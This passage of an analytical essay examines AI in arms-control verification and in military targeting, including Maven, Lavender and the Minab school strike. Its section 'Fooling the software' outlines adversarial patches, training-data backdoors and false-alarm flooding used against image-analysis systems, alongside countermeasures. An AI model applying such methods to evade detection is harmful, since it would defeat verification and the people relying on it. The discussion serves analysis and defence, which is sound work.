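Their second proposal is simpler and might be more useful in a crisis. A state would place heavy barriers, such as concrete blocks or shipping containers, in front of the bunkers where it stores warheads, and radar satellites could check that nobody had moved them. The barriers would reveal nothing about the bunkers' contents, and the state would not need its rival's permission to place them. In Fearon's terms this is an informative signal, because a government about to use its weapons would not want to have to clear the barriers first. It is less certain that a satellite would notice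 if a crew moved a container and carefully put it back. Patton and Podvig outline a field experiment to test this, and another for the silo display, but they have no results yet.

A government that catches its rival cheating may not want to publish its own spy photographs, because they would reveal how good its cameras are. It can publish a commercial satellite image instead, which other countries can check for themselves.

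### Fooling the software

A state that wanted to cheat could try to deceive the image-analysis program instead of hiding from the satellite. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) treats such attacks as a growing threat to satellite analysis and cites many of the experiments. In one, Adhikari and colleagues showed in 2020 that a patterned patch covering only part of a large military object, such as an aircraft, could stop a detector from recognising it in aerial images. Du and colleagues went further in 2022 by putting printed patches on and around real cars. Another method is to plant a backdoor by tampering with the training data so that the program ignores anything carrying a chosen mark.

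A patch that hides an aircraft from the software would not hide it from a person, who would see an aircraft with a strange pattern on it. Analysts should therefore look at a random sample of the images that the software has passed as harmless. If they checked 1 percent of them, they would have a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one image of an aircraft that stayed hidden from the software for 100 days. Camouflage nets and hangars are harder to counter because they also hide aircraft from people.

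A state could also try the opposite attack and overwhelm the analysts with false alarms. It could park harmless lorries in suspicious places until the share of flagged images rose from 0.1 to 1 percent, giving the analysts 1,800 alerts a year instead of 180. They might then raise the threshold for an alert and miss more real violations.

An agreement can reduce the incentive to hide weapons in a way that better software cannot. American and Russian arms control has included a rule against interfering with satellites since 1972. Under such a rule, deliberately concealing a bomber from the other side's analysis would itself be a violation, even if the number of bombers was legal. A state caught using an adversarial patch would have trouble giving an innocent explanation for it.

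AI can also help a state conceal a new weapons programme. Allison and Herzog argue that commercial demand keeps improving the general-purpose models that might help a country design a bomb, while governments usually improve their detection tools in bursts after a crisis, as when they reformed inspections after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. Useful detection software may sit unused for years while agencies argue over sovereignty, commercial secrecy and testing. They built a model of this in which a state's ability to hide starts at 20 and the world's ability to detect it starts at 50. They chose these numbers themselves and say the model is not meant to predict anything, so it shows how a lead in detection could disappear but not how likely that is. Their point about slow agencies seems the most solid part of the argument, and better algorithms would do little to speed those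 agencies up.

### Whether governments want an agreement

Early in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government would accept, and Daley stresses that no seismologist had calculated either one. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which most needed inspections. Negotiators settled on New START's 18 inspections in much the same way.

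Technical work can still prepare for a new limit before anyone has agreed to one. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and negotiators later built those methods into the verification system of the 1996 test ban treaty. Experiments with open silos and radar reflectors could begin now, and Patton and Podvig suggest using one of the 50 US silos that have no missiles in them.

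Verification does not seem to have been the main obstacle to arms control in 2026. Russia offered to keep to the old limits without inspections, and the United States declined because it wanted China included. Trump said before the Shenzhen meeting that when he asks China to stop building nuclear weapons, its leaders ask whether he will give up 2,000 of his. But the Arms Control Association noted that Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

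China may have the most to lose from being open because it has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, and secrecy helps to protect them. Morić and Korda expect China to become more willing to talk as it grows more confident that its forces would survive an attack. If they are right, satellites and software that make Chinese missiles easier to find could delay an arms control agreement, even though the same tools would later help to verify it.

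## How AI targeting is meant to spare civilians

An officer choosing targets in a war may have only minutes, and misreading a satellite image can kill the people in it. The humanitarian case for AI targeting is that officers who know more about a target and the people near it will find it easier to respect the two main limits that the laws of war set on targeting. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage.

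Targeting has eight steps: finding an object, identifying it, checking lists of protected sites, estimating how many civilians are nearby, choosing a weapon, approving the strike, carrying it out and assessing the damage. Software could help with each step, though it helps more with some than others.

### Finding and identifying a target

Before Project Maven started, AI experts advised the Pentagon to pick a narrow problem with plenty of data, where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be disastrous, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Labelling drone footage came close to meeting these criteria, but Maven now also helps select targets, which falls well short of them.

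The name "Maven" refers to two systems (Breaking Defense, 2025). NGA Maven, run by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, analyses images. The Maven Smart System is Palantir's wider platform, on which officers can also plan a strike. NATO's own version reached full technical capability in June 2026, according to NATO (2026).

People labelled at least 4 million images of military objects to train the image software, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. The software draws a yellow box around each possible target it detects, and blue boxes mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. Without software, nobody would look at most of the images that might show a tank or civilians near it.

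An analyst then confirms or rejects the label, and can compare it with radar, intercepted signals and documents on the same map. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first ran Maven, said people used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Analysts freed from collecting data could spend much longer checking each target, but they could also get through many more targets.

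Public measurements of Maven's accuracy are few and old. A week after the first combat trials began in late 2017, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. In Pentagon figures published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad conditions. The two tests may have used very different objects and images, so the lower figure doesn't show that the software got worse. The 2024 figures also don't describe the models of late 2026.

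Newer official statements are mostly about speed. Everforth ECS's *The Maven Program* reports that the agency's director said in 2025 that the delay before Maven's models produce a result had improved by 80 percent in a year. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes the accuracy as high. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a newer accuracy figure, and *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) lists how well AI performs on the battlefield among the details still hidden from the public. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, told NPR (2026) that people had assured her the errors could be kept well under control, but she thinks this claim needs continual testing.

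A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how often a program mistakes civilian objects for military targets, which is the error that matters most to civilians. Two programs that are both right 60 percent of the time could differ widely in how often they label a bus as a missile launcher, which endangers the passengers, and how often they overlook a tank, which helps the enemy.

The software's benefit also depends on whether people keep searching for themselves. Suppose the 2024 figures mean that Maven finds 60 percent of the real targets in a set of images and analysts find 84 percent. If analysts search every image and also check Maven's yellow boxes, they would find about 94 percent, provided their errors are independent of Maven's. If they check only the boxes, they can find at most 60 percent. Similarly, software that looks for civilians helps much more when the officer using it is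 also looking for them.

Users can help correct the software's weaknesses. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers noticed that the algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. This is a good way to fix problems that soldiers can see, but in a war they may never learn that the software mislabeled a vehicle they destroyed.

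### Accurate guidance and correct identification

Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett point out in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) that armed forces can now hit a target to within metres anywhere in the world but still misidentify targets. A strike is precise in the technical sense if it hits what the officer meant to hit.

Suppose analysts identify 90 out of 100 targets correctly, and the weapon hits its aim point 95 percent of the time. About 86 strikes would then hit a real military target. Perfect guidance would raise this only to 90, because the other ten aim points are wrong. A perfectly guided weapon would also destroy all ten of the wrong buildings, while one that hits half the time would destroy five.

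Better guidance spares many lives because weapons that miss a correct target often hit what is nearby. It also allows a smaller warhead, and halving the distance at which a warhead is dangerous cuts the area it endangers to a quarter. Both gains depend on someone having chosen the right building.

In 2026, an American Tomahawk missile struck a school in Minab, Iran. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Improving the missile could not have corrected an old database entry, but software that compared old and new images might have detected the wall.

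### Checking for civilians

The third step is to search for protected places near the target. The United States keeps a No Strike List of civilian facilities around the world. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that requires officers to check a proposed target against this list and any others the commander selects. The tool searches within a chosen distance for schools, hospitals, housing and similar sites, and the commander also decides how often to repeat the search during the targeting process. Doubling the distance quadruples the area searched, so an officer in a dense city could face a long list of warnings, and a commander in a hurry would be tempted to reduce the distance.

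Palantir's engineers acknowledge that the No Strike List can be out of date. If 3 percent of buildings near military sites changed use each year, about 26 percent of the entries for those buildings would be wrong after ten years without an update. Software could show the age of each entry and stop treating old entries as current until someone has looked at a recent image. It could also flag visible changes such as a new wall, a playground or a separate entrance. Analysts use the same kind of change detection at missile bases, and it doesn't require software that can recognize a school.

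Image recognition could also look for the red cross and red crescent, which mark hospitals, ambulances and medics. Finding one would be a good reason to stop a strike. Their simple shapes and strong colours should make them fairly easy to find, but a program could still miss one under dust or shadow, and some hospitals display none. The law protects a hospital whether or not an emblem is visible, so failing to find one does not justify a strike.

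Estimating how many civilians are present is hard because they move. Palantir's software can search phone locations, social media, photographs and aid workers' reports for signs of civilians, which officers rarely have time to do by hand. Officers then confirm or reject what it finds. Lauren Spink, an adviser at the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, thinks AI could help armed forces reduce civilian casualties. She thinks it could also help predict how a weapon would damage infrastructure that civilians depend on, based on local terrain and building materials.

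Phone data and drone video miss some civilians in predictable ways. Young children don't carry phones, and a government may cut off the mobile network during a war. Drone video doesn't show people sheltering in a basement. An officer therefore needs to know how likely it is that civilians are present when the targeting software finds none.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 buildings proposed as targets have civilians inside, and targeting software detects civilians in 80 percent of those buildings and raises a false alarm at 5 percent of the others. It would flag 240 of the buildings with civilians and miss 60. It would also clear 665 buildings without civilians, so 60 of the 725 cleared buildings, or about 8 percent, would still have civilians inside. If commanders called off every flagged strike, the share of strikes that hit civilians would fall from 30 percent to about 8 percent. An improvement this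 large is the best reason to take the humanitarian case seriously. These numbers are invented, and armed forces would need to publish real ones before anyone could say how much such a tool helps.

David Deptula, a retired general who led American air operations early in the Afghan war, values these tools but doubts they would matter in a war with China. He expects thousands of targets a day, mostly military forces and bunkers with few civilians nearby. A Pentagon official said the risk to civilians would be much higher when speed is central, and that Chinese jamming could divert weapons from military targets to civilian ones. If so, the kind of war that could kill the most people would also leave the least time to use these tools.

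### Choosing a weapon, approving the strike and assessing the damage

Once an officer has selected a target, the Maven Smart System proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the officer compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, according to CSIS. These criteria are sensible for hitting a target quickly, but none measures danger to civilians. A system that ranked the smallest adequate warhead first, or suggested waiting until a nearby market had closed, would protect civilians much better. Engineers could build such a system, but somebody has to ask for it.

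Approval is the main human safeguard. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, operators click to approve or reject targets, put them in order and send instructions directly to weapons. Better information could help them decide faster and more carefully. Deptula recalls that in 2015 approval for a target in Syria could take over 45 days, because the rules for some targets required certainty that there would be no collateral damage. Software that checked quickly for civilians might shorten such delays without weakening that requirement.

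The army's ambitions leave much less time for checking. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Probasco says that army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 did nothing but make these decisions, each would get 72 seconds of one person's time. The Modern War Institute argues that a last-moment human override is the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's mistakes, since the officer has little time and incomplete information. That seems right. An officer who helped choose the data and set the search distance a week earlier has probably done more to protect civilians than one who sees the finished target for a minute.

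CSIS writes that the system can speed up targeting without sacrificing the quality of judgment, but its evidence is about the number of staff and targets. An exercise against practice targets cannot show how many civilians a faster targeting cell would kill.

During the strike, live video may let an operator divert the weapon if civilians appear, and software could watch the video for them continuously. Afterwards, officers use images and other intelligence to assess the damage and can store the results in Maven. If they also recorded civilian casualties and compared them with their predictions, they could identify which predictions were consistently too low. Images of rubble rarely show how many people are underneath, so counting casualties would require investigators, witnesses and hospital records. Software trained only on drone footage of the aftermath would miss hidden deaths and predict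 that most strikes kill only the target.

### Whether officers defer to the software

Many people fear that officers will approve whatever the computer recommends. Fortune (2024) repeated accounts, which it could not verify, from anonymous Israeli officers who said they had spent only seconds checking each name on an AI-generated list in Gaza. Experiments with military personnel have so far found little sign of such blind trust, and have often found distrust instead.

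The largest study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a close copy of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who judged whether to approve strikes. Some participants got their information from the AI system and others from human intelligence officers. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human officers, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, but the gap disappeared when they received more detailed information (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). The researchers found no automation bias. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

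*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether the aircraft in each of ten pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. Usually an AI or a human analyst then offered advice, which was wrong about half the time, and participants could change their answer. The comparison between the groups used the five easier pictures, where participants could see all the features they needed.

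| Result when the adviser was an AI | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, counting only trials with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI's advice was right, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. They also paid more attention to the adviser's quality, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested and trained. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no significant difference to them. The paper suggests that military education may explain the gap between the groups, but it did not test this. The cadets were also better at the task in practice, with 77 percent correct against 52 percent for the public, but the difference between the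 groups remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

The last row, which the paper counts as algorithm aversion, probably exaggerates people's distrust. If the advice was right in half of the trials, cadets kept their first answer in almost nine out of ten of those trials, and many of those answers must already have been correct. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from cadets' confidence in their own answers. They also could not test whether participants would overlook something the software did not flag, which is the mistake most likely to matter when a program fails to detect civilians.

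A third experiment, reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, tested AI-style labels on video made to look live. In it, 81 Australian officer cadets watched clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels, which could be right or wrong. The labels made no significant difference, but what the stranger was holding did. In the sharper version of one setting, the published estimates imply that cadets made the right decision about 93 percent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29 percent of the time when it was a camera. Most of the mistakes would therefore have been shots at people with cameras, which a correct label should help prevent. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels might be wrong, and the sample was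 too small to rule out a modest effect from the labels.

An officer who distrusts targeting software can save lives by rejecting a mistaken target, but may kill civilians by ignoring a correct warning that a building is full of people. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and her co-authors, the ship's computer had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected the result under extreme stress. Explanations that make officers trust AI as much as they trust human analysts therefore help civilians only if the AI is as reliable as those analysts.

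Participants in all three experiments made only a few decisions, knew that researchers were watching, and had no superior demanding more targets. Kahn and colleagues point out that an armed force could also order its officers to trust the software more than its accuracy warrants, which would cause harm even if no individual was biased. They cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

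### More strikes and less harm in each

Even if AI makes every strike safer, it can increase the number of civilians killed:

total civilian harm = number of strikes × average harm per strike

Total civilian harm is, by definition, the number of strikes multiplied by the average harm per strike. Detecting civilians lowers the harm per strike, while faster targeting raises the number of strikes.

In the earlier example, software reduced the share of strikes that hit buildings with civilians inside from 30 percent to about 8 percent. If commanders still carried out 1,000 strikes, the number that hit such buildings would fall from 300 to 83. If they used the time saved to carry out 3,600 strikes, about 300 would again hit such buildings.

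Shereshevsky gives a more extreme illustration. A traditional process run by people might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. Over a year this comes to:

50 × 365 = 18,250 targets, or about 180 times as many

If the army struck every target, average harm per strike would have to fall by more than 99 percent to keep total harm the same. With the improvement in the example above, it would still be about 50 times higher.

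| Increase in strikes | Cut in harm per strike needed to keep total harm the same |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% |
| 10 times | 90% |
| 50 times | 98% |
| About 180 times | 99.5% |

The third row is close to what officials say about Maven. An anonymous official quoted in Manson's book said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Hvylya similarly reports a rise from 100 targets a day to 5,000.

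However, an army may run out of missiles before it strikes every target the software identifies, and its commanders may reject most of those targets. If they struck only one in ten of the 18,250 targets, there would be about 18 times as many strikes as before, rather than 180 times. Speed may also shorten a war without adding strikes. If an army needs 5,000 strikes to win, making them in a week instead of a year might spare civilians from hunger, disease and displacement. This assumes that the army stops striking once it has won and that the enemy accepts defeat.

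### What happens to restraint when targets are plentiful

The law does not require armed forces to attack every lawful target, and they often leave some alone for moral or practical reasons, or because they lack the capacity to attack them all. Houston Cantwell, a retired American general, gave Air & Space Forces Magazine an example from 2010. He was flying over an Afghan town when a convoy came under fire from several buildings. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings, but he and his wingman held back because they feared for the people in the neighbouring houses. A gunship with more suitable weapons dealt with the attackers 15 minutes later.

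Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that AI targeting threatens this kind of restraint. The army used to cause far less destruction than the law would permit because its analysts could find only a few targets, and software removes much of that limit. Even if every strike is lawful, the destruction could be far greater than before. Shereshevsky worries most about wars between bitter enemies, where moral restraint is already weak and each side wants to hit as many targets as it can. His own experiment offers a hint of support, since participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, as a reader noted in a comment under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

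He says the argument about restraint is theoretical. It is strongest where a shortage of analysts held an army back. It applies less to decisions like Cantwell's, since he had the target, the weapon and the legal right to use it. Software would weaken that kind of restraint only indirectly, by leaving officers less time to think about each case or by making a strike feel routine. Restraint can also do harm. Deptula says strict rules once made the United States pass up a chance to kill the Taliban's leader, and asks how many people died as a result.

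Shereshevsky and Shany suggest tightening proportionality for strikes that rely on these systems. The law could presume a strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed number, or allow such harm only when the target was especially valuable. Such rules would restore some of the limit that software removes, but commanders would have an incentive to call every target valuable. Defenders might also place more troops among civilians, because enough bystanders would make an attack illegal.

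Nobody knows how much destruction the same armies would cause without AI. Bombers flattened whole cities in the Second World War without targeting software. An army determined to attack a crowded city might do so without AI, using worse information and larger bombs, in which case AI could save lives even while it speeds up the campaign. But if an army would have stopped when its analysts ran out of targets, AI leads to strikes that would not otherwise have happened.

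Military records could help distinguish these cases. Researchers would want to know how many of the targets struck had already been found by analysts without the software, and what share of the software's suggestions commanders rejected as the list grew. If commanders rejected half of 100 suggested targets but only a tenth of 5,000, that would suggest they had become less restrained, unless the later targets were better. Systems like Maven may well store much of this information already, so the main obstacle is probably secrecy.

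## Civilian harm in campaigns that used AI targeting

Armed forces keep most of their strike records secret, so outsiders usually judge AI targeting by counting deaths in the campaigns that used it. It is much harder to tell how many of those deaths the software caused, because armies often adopt it while also loosening their rules, enlarging target lists or starting a new war.

### Somalia before and after Maven

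*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Project Maven's image-recognition software reached Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase where American special forces were stationed. Namir Shabibi investigated the software's effects for Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, and for The Intercept, which published his findings as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). He compared the two years before the software arrived with the two years after. The counts below come from *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, and the rates and ratios are calculated from those counts.

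| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from striking more often and about 19 from the higher death rate.

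The last row suggests that the death rate rose because strikes harmed civilians more often, rather than because each harmful strike killed more people. About 9 of 64 strikes harmed civilians in the first period and at least 31 of 153 in the second, with between two and three deaths per harmful strike in both. But these numbers are small, and if the true risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time.

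The rules for strikes also changed in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, when President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, officers had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed that standard, let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm in each. The "before" period includes those nine months under looser rules, so it is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of either Maven or the new rules. Starting the comparison in April 2017 would separate the two effects better, but it would leave even fewer strikes to count.

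The Pentagon has not disclosed which strikes used Maven, and Shabibi himself writes that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible". There is no published accuracy figure for Somalia. Katrina Manson's book on Maven says that the first models correctly detected less than 30 percent of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 percent. They may have done better in Somalia, because their developers first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. This made it a convenient place to try unproven software, even though it was hard to find out there whether the software harmed anyone.

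The number of deaths is disputed. By early 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of strikes and raids, a woman and a child killed in April 2018, according to The Intercept (2020). It has since raised its total to five deaths. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 deaths since 2007, counting only incidents with fair or confirmed reporting. Shabibi's two minimums add up to 104 in four years, so they probably include some weaker reports. This would matter little to the comparison if the reports were equally weak in both periods. But if local reporting improved after 2017, part of the increase in recorded deaths is due to better reporting.

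The Somali record does not show that Maven made strikes more dangerous, but it also does not support the claim that the software spared civilians. Strikes increased, as one would expect from a program designed to find more targets faster.

### A vehicle in Barisha

A single strike in Syria provides clearer evidence of AI's causal role. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near Barisha. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

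One of the men inside, Barakat, told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

The software correctly detected a vehicle, so an accuracy test would count this as a success. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was the decision to treat the vehicle as a threat. But the soldiers would probably not have attacked the vehicle if they had not noticed it. Better detection can lead to civilian deaths even when the software makes no error, if the people using it are too quick to see a threat.

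The evidence is rarely this specific, even when an official says AI helped. After American air strikes in Iraq in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to identify the targets. Airwars calls this the first such public statement about individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. But The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had helped to select a particular target, which leaves outsiders little chance of finding out.

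### Gospel, Lavender and permitted civilian deaths in Gaza

Israel used at least two AI targeting systems in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Most public information about Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), published by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call. Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

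The Israeli army has openly praised Gospel for producing targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, its former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that AI had produced 100 a day during the short war of 2021, half of which the army attacked.

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender learned from data on known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Changing phones or addresses often could raise a person's score. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people. The army approved its wide use about two weeks into the war, after staff checked several hundred names and judged about 90 percent correct. Officers then spent around 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

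If 10 percent of 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender had marked about 3,700 people who did not belong to an armed group. That is about one in 600 Gaza residents outside armed groups, so a program can have a very low false-alarm rate and still endanger thousands of people. The 90 percent figure also depends on who counts as a member, so a check made under one definition is little help in estimating the error rate under another. One officer told Abraham that when the army used a broader definition, the software began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

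The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. In reply to the investigation, it called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It said that analysts had to examine each target independently, and that it did not strike when the expected civilian harm was excessive. The army's account differs from the investigation's less on what the software produced than on how officers used it. Outsiders cannot check how officers used it without the records of individual approvals.

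Abraham's sources also said that the army would accept killing up to 15 or 20 bystanders for each junior militant in the first weeks of the war, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. The army often bombed junior militants at home, using unguided bombs to save more expensive ones. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters* (Kingsley, Odenheimer and colleagues, 2024), a New York Times investigation, similarly found that an order on 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza the limit had rarely reached ten. The army acknowledged changing its rules but said it still followed the law.

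These limits probably mattered more than Lavender's errors. Suppose an army bombs 100 homes, its software has identified 90 of the targets correctly, and each strike kills the target and five bystanders. The strikes would kill 510 civilians, including the ten people wrongly identified. Perfect software would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and save 60 of these people, or 12 percent. A stricter limit that reduced the average from five bystanders to one would save 400, or 78 percent, with the same software.

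The software and the limits also reinforced each other. According to Abraham's sources, the army had marked only senior commanders for this kind of attack before the war. Once it decided to attack junior members too, it needed thousands of names, which analysts could not have produced quickly by hand.

Suppose an army makes 100 strikes that each kill one bystander. If looser limits raise the average to four, 400 people die. If software instead raises the number of strikes to 1,000, then 1,000 people die. With both changes, 4,000 people die. Of the 3,900 additional deaths, the looser limits alone account for 300 and the software alone accounts for 900. The other 2,700 happen only because the army made both changes, so there is no single correct way to divide them between the two.

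Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 dead by the end of 2025, without separating fighters from civilians. Nobody outside the Israeli army knows how many died in strikes on targets generated by Gospel or Lavender. The scale of the destruction still shows that a campaign can use AI targeting and cause enormous civilian harm when commanders permit it.

### How a school in Minab stayed on the target list

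On 28 February 2026, about an hour after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). AP (2026) found that the number of munitions and a complete list of the dead had not been established.

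The building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, and American databases still listed it as military. By 2018, satellite images showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main target database. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, relays these details from Bloomberg, which reported the analyst's remarks in June 2026 and published a further investigation in September.

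The main database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times but did not update its record.

Central Command then used the outdated data to create coordinates for the strike, according to preliminary findings described by The New York Times (2026). Intelligence officers are supposed to check old records against newer images. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software contained warnings to re-verify old intelligence, but that senior officials ignored them for "expediency" (relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

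### What Maven contributed

Early accounts mostly did not blame AI. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they considered a common human mistake. In The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a former senior defence official said the site had probably been on a target list already, since the United States had spent decades planning for a war with Iran.

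Bloomberg later reported that Maven had a larger role. Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System along with other candidate targets, and the system recommended striking it on the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review said some people at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or contradictory records. Torpey says it is unclear why they expected this.

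A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that there was no evidence its software was at fault, and that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. Whoever is responsible, officers may stop checking the records if they wrongly believe the software does so. Better training or a plain warning on the screen could have corrected that belief.

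Officers thus seem to have trusted the software's recommendations while ignoring warnings about old intelligence. Experiments on automation bias have looked for a different pattern, in which people defer to the machine in general. Officers under pressure to deliver a large opening attack have a reason to accept recommendations to strike and to ignore warnings that get in the way. Making them trust software more would not relieve that pressure.

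The accounts also differ on the role of Claude, the general-purpose language model inside Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Washington Post reports that Maven, which it describes as partly powered by Claude, suggested targets, provided their coordinates and ranked them. No public evidence shows that Claude had anything to do with the Minab target.

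A general-purpose model can also introduce new errors. Torpey describes a separate episode in which a chatbot gave an American analyst false information that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. In Minab, the false information came from an old human record that passed through newer software.

Outdated records have also led to deadly strikes without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA, using outdated maps, had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and some officers apparently made the same assumption about Maven in 2026.

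Speed probably made the mistake harder to catch. The first day's total of more than 1,000 targets averages about one every 86 seconds, and Bloomberg's sources said this pace left less time to confirm them. Work on target lists was done in minutes instead of hours. Even if only one record in a thousand wrongly listed a school as a target, an attack on this scale would be expected to hit one. Maven did not create the false record, but it may well have helped turn it into a strike before anyone checked it closely.

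### Fewer people to check

The Pentagon had also dismissed most of the people whose job was to prevent such mistakes. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, established in 2023, shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). The center has since been developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments.

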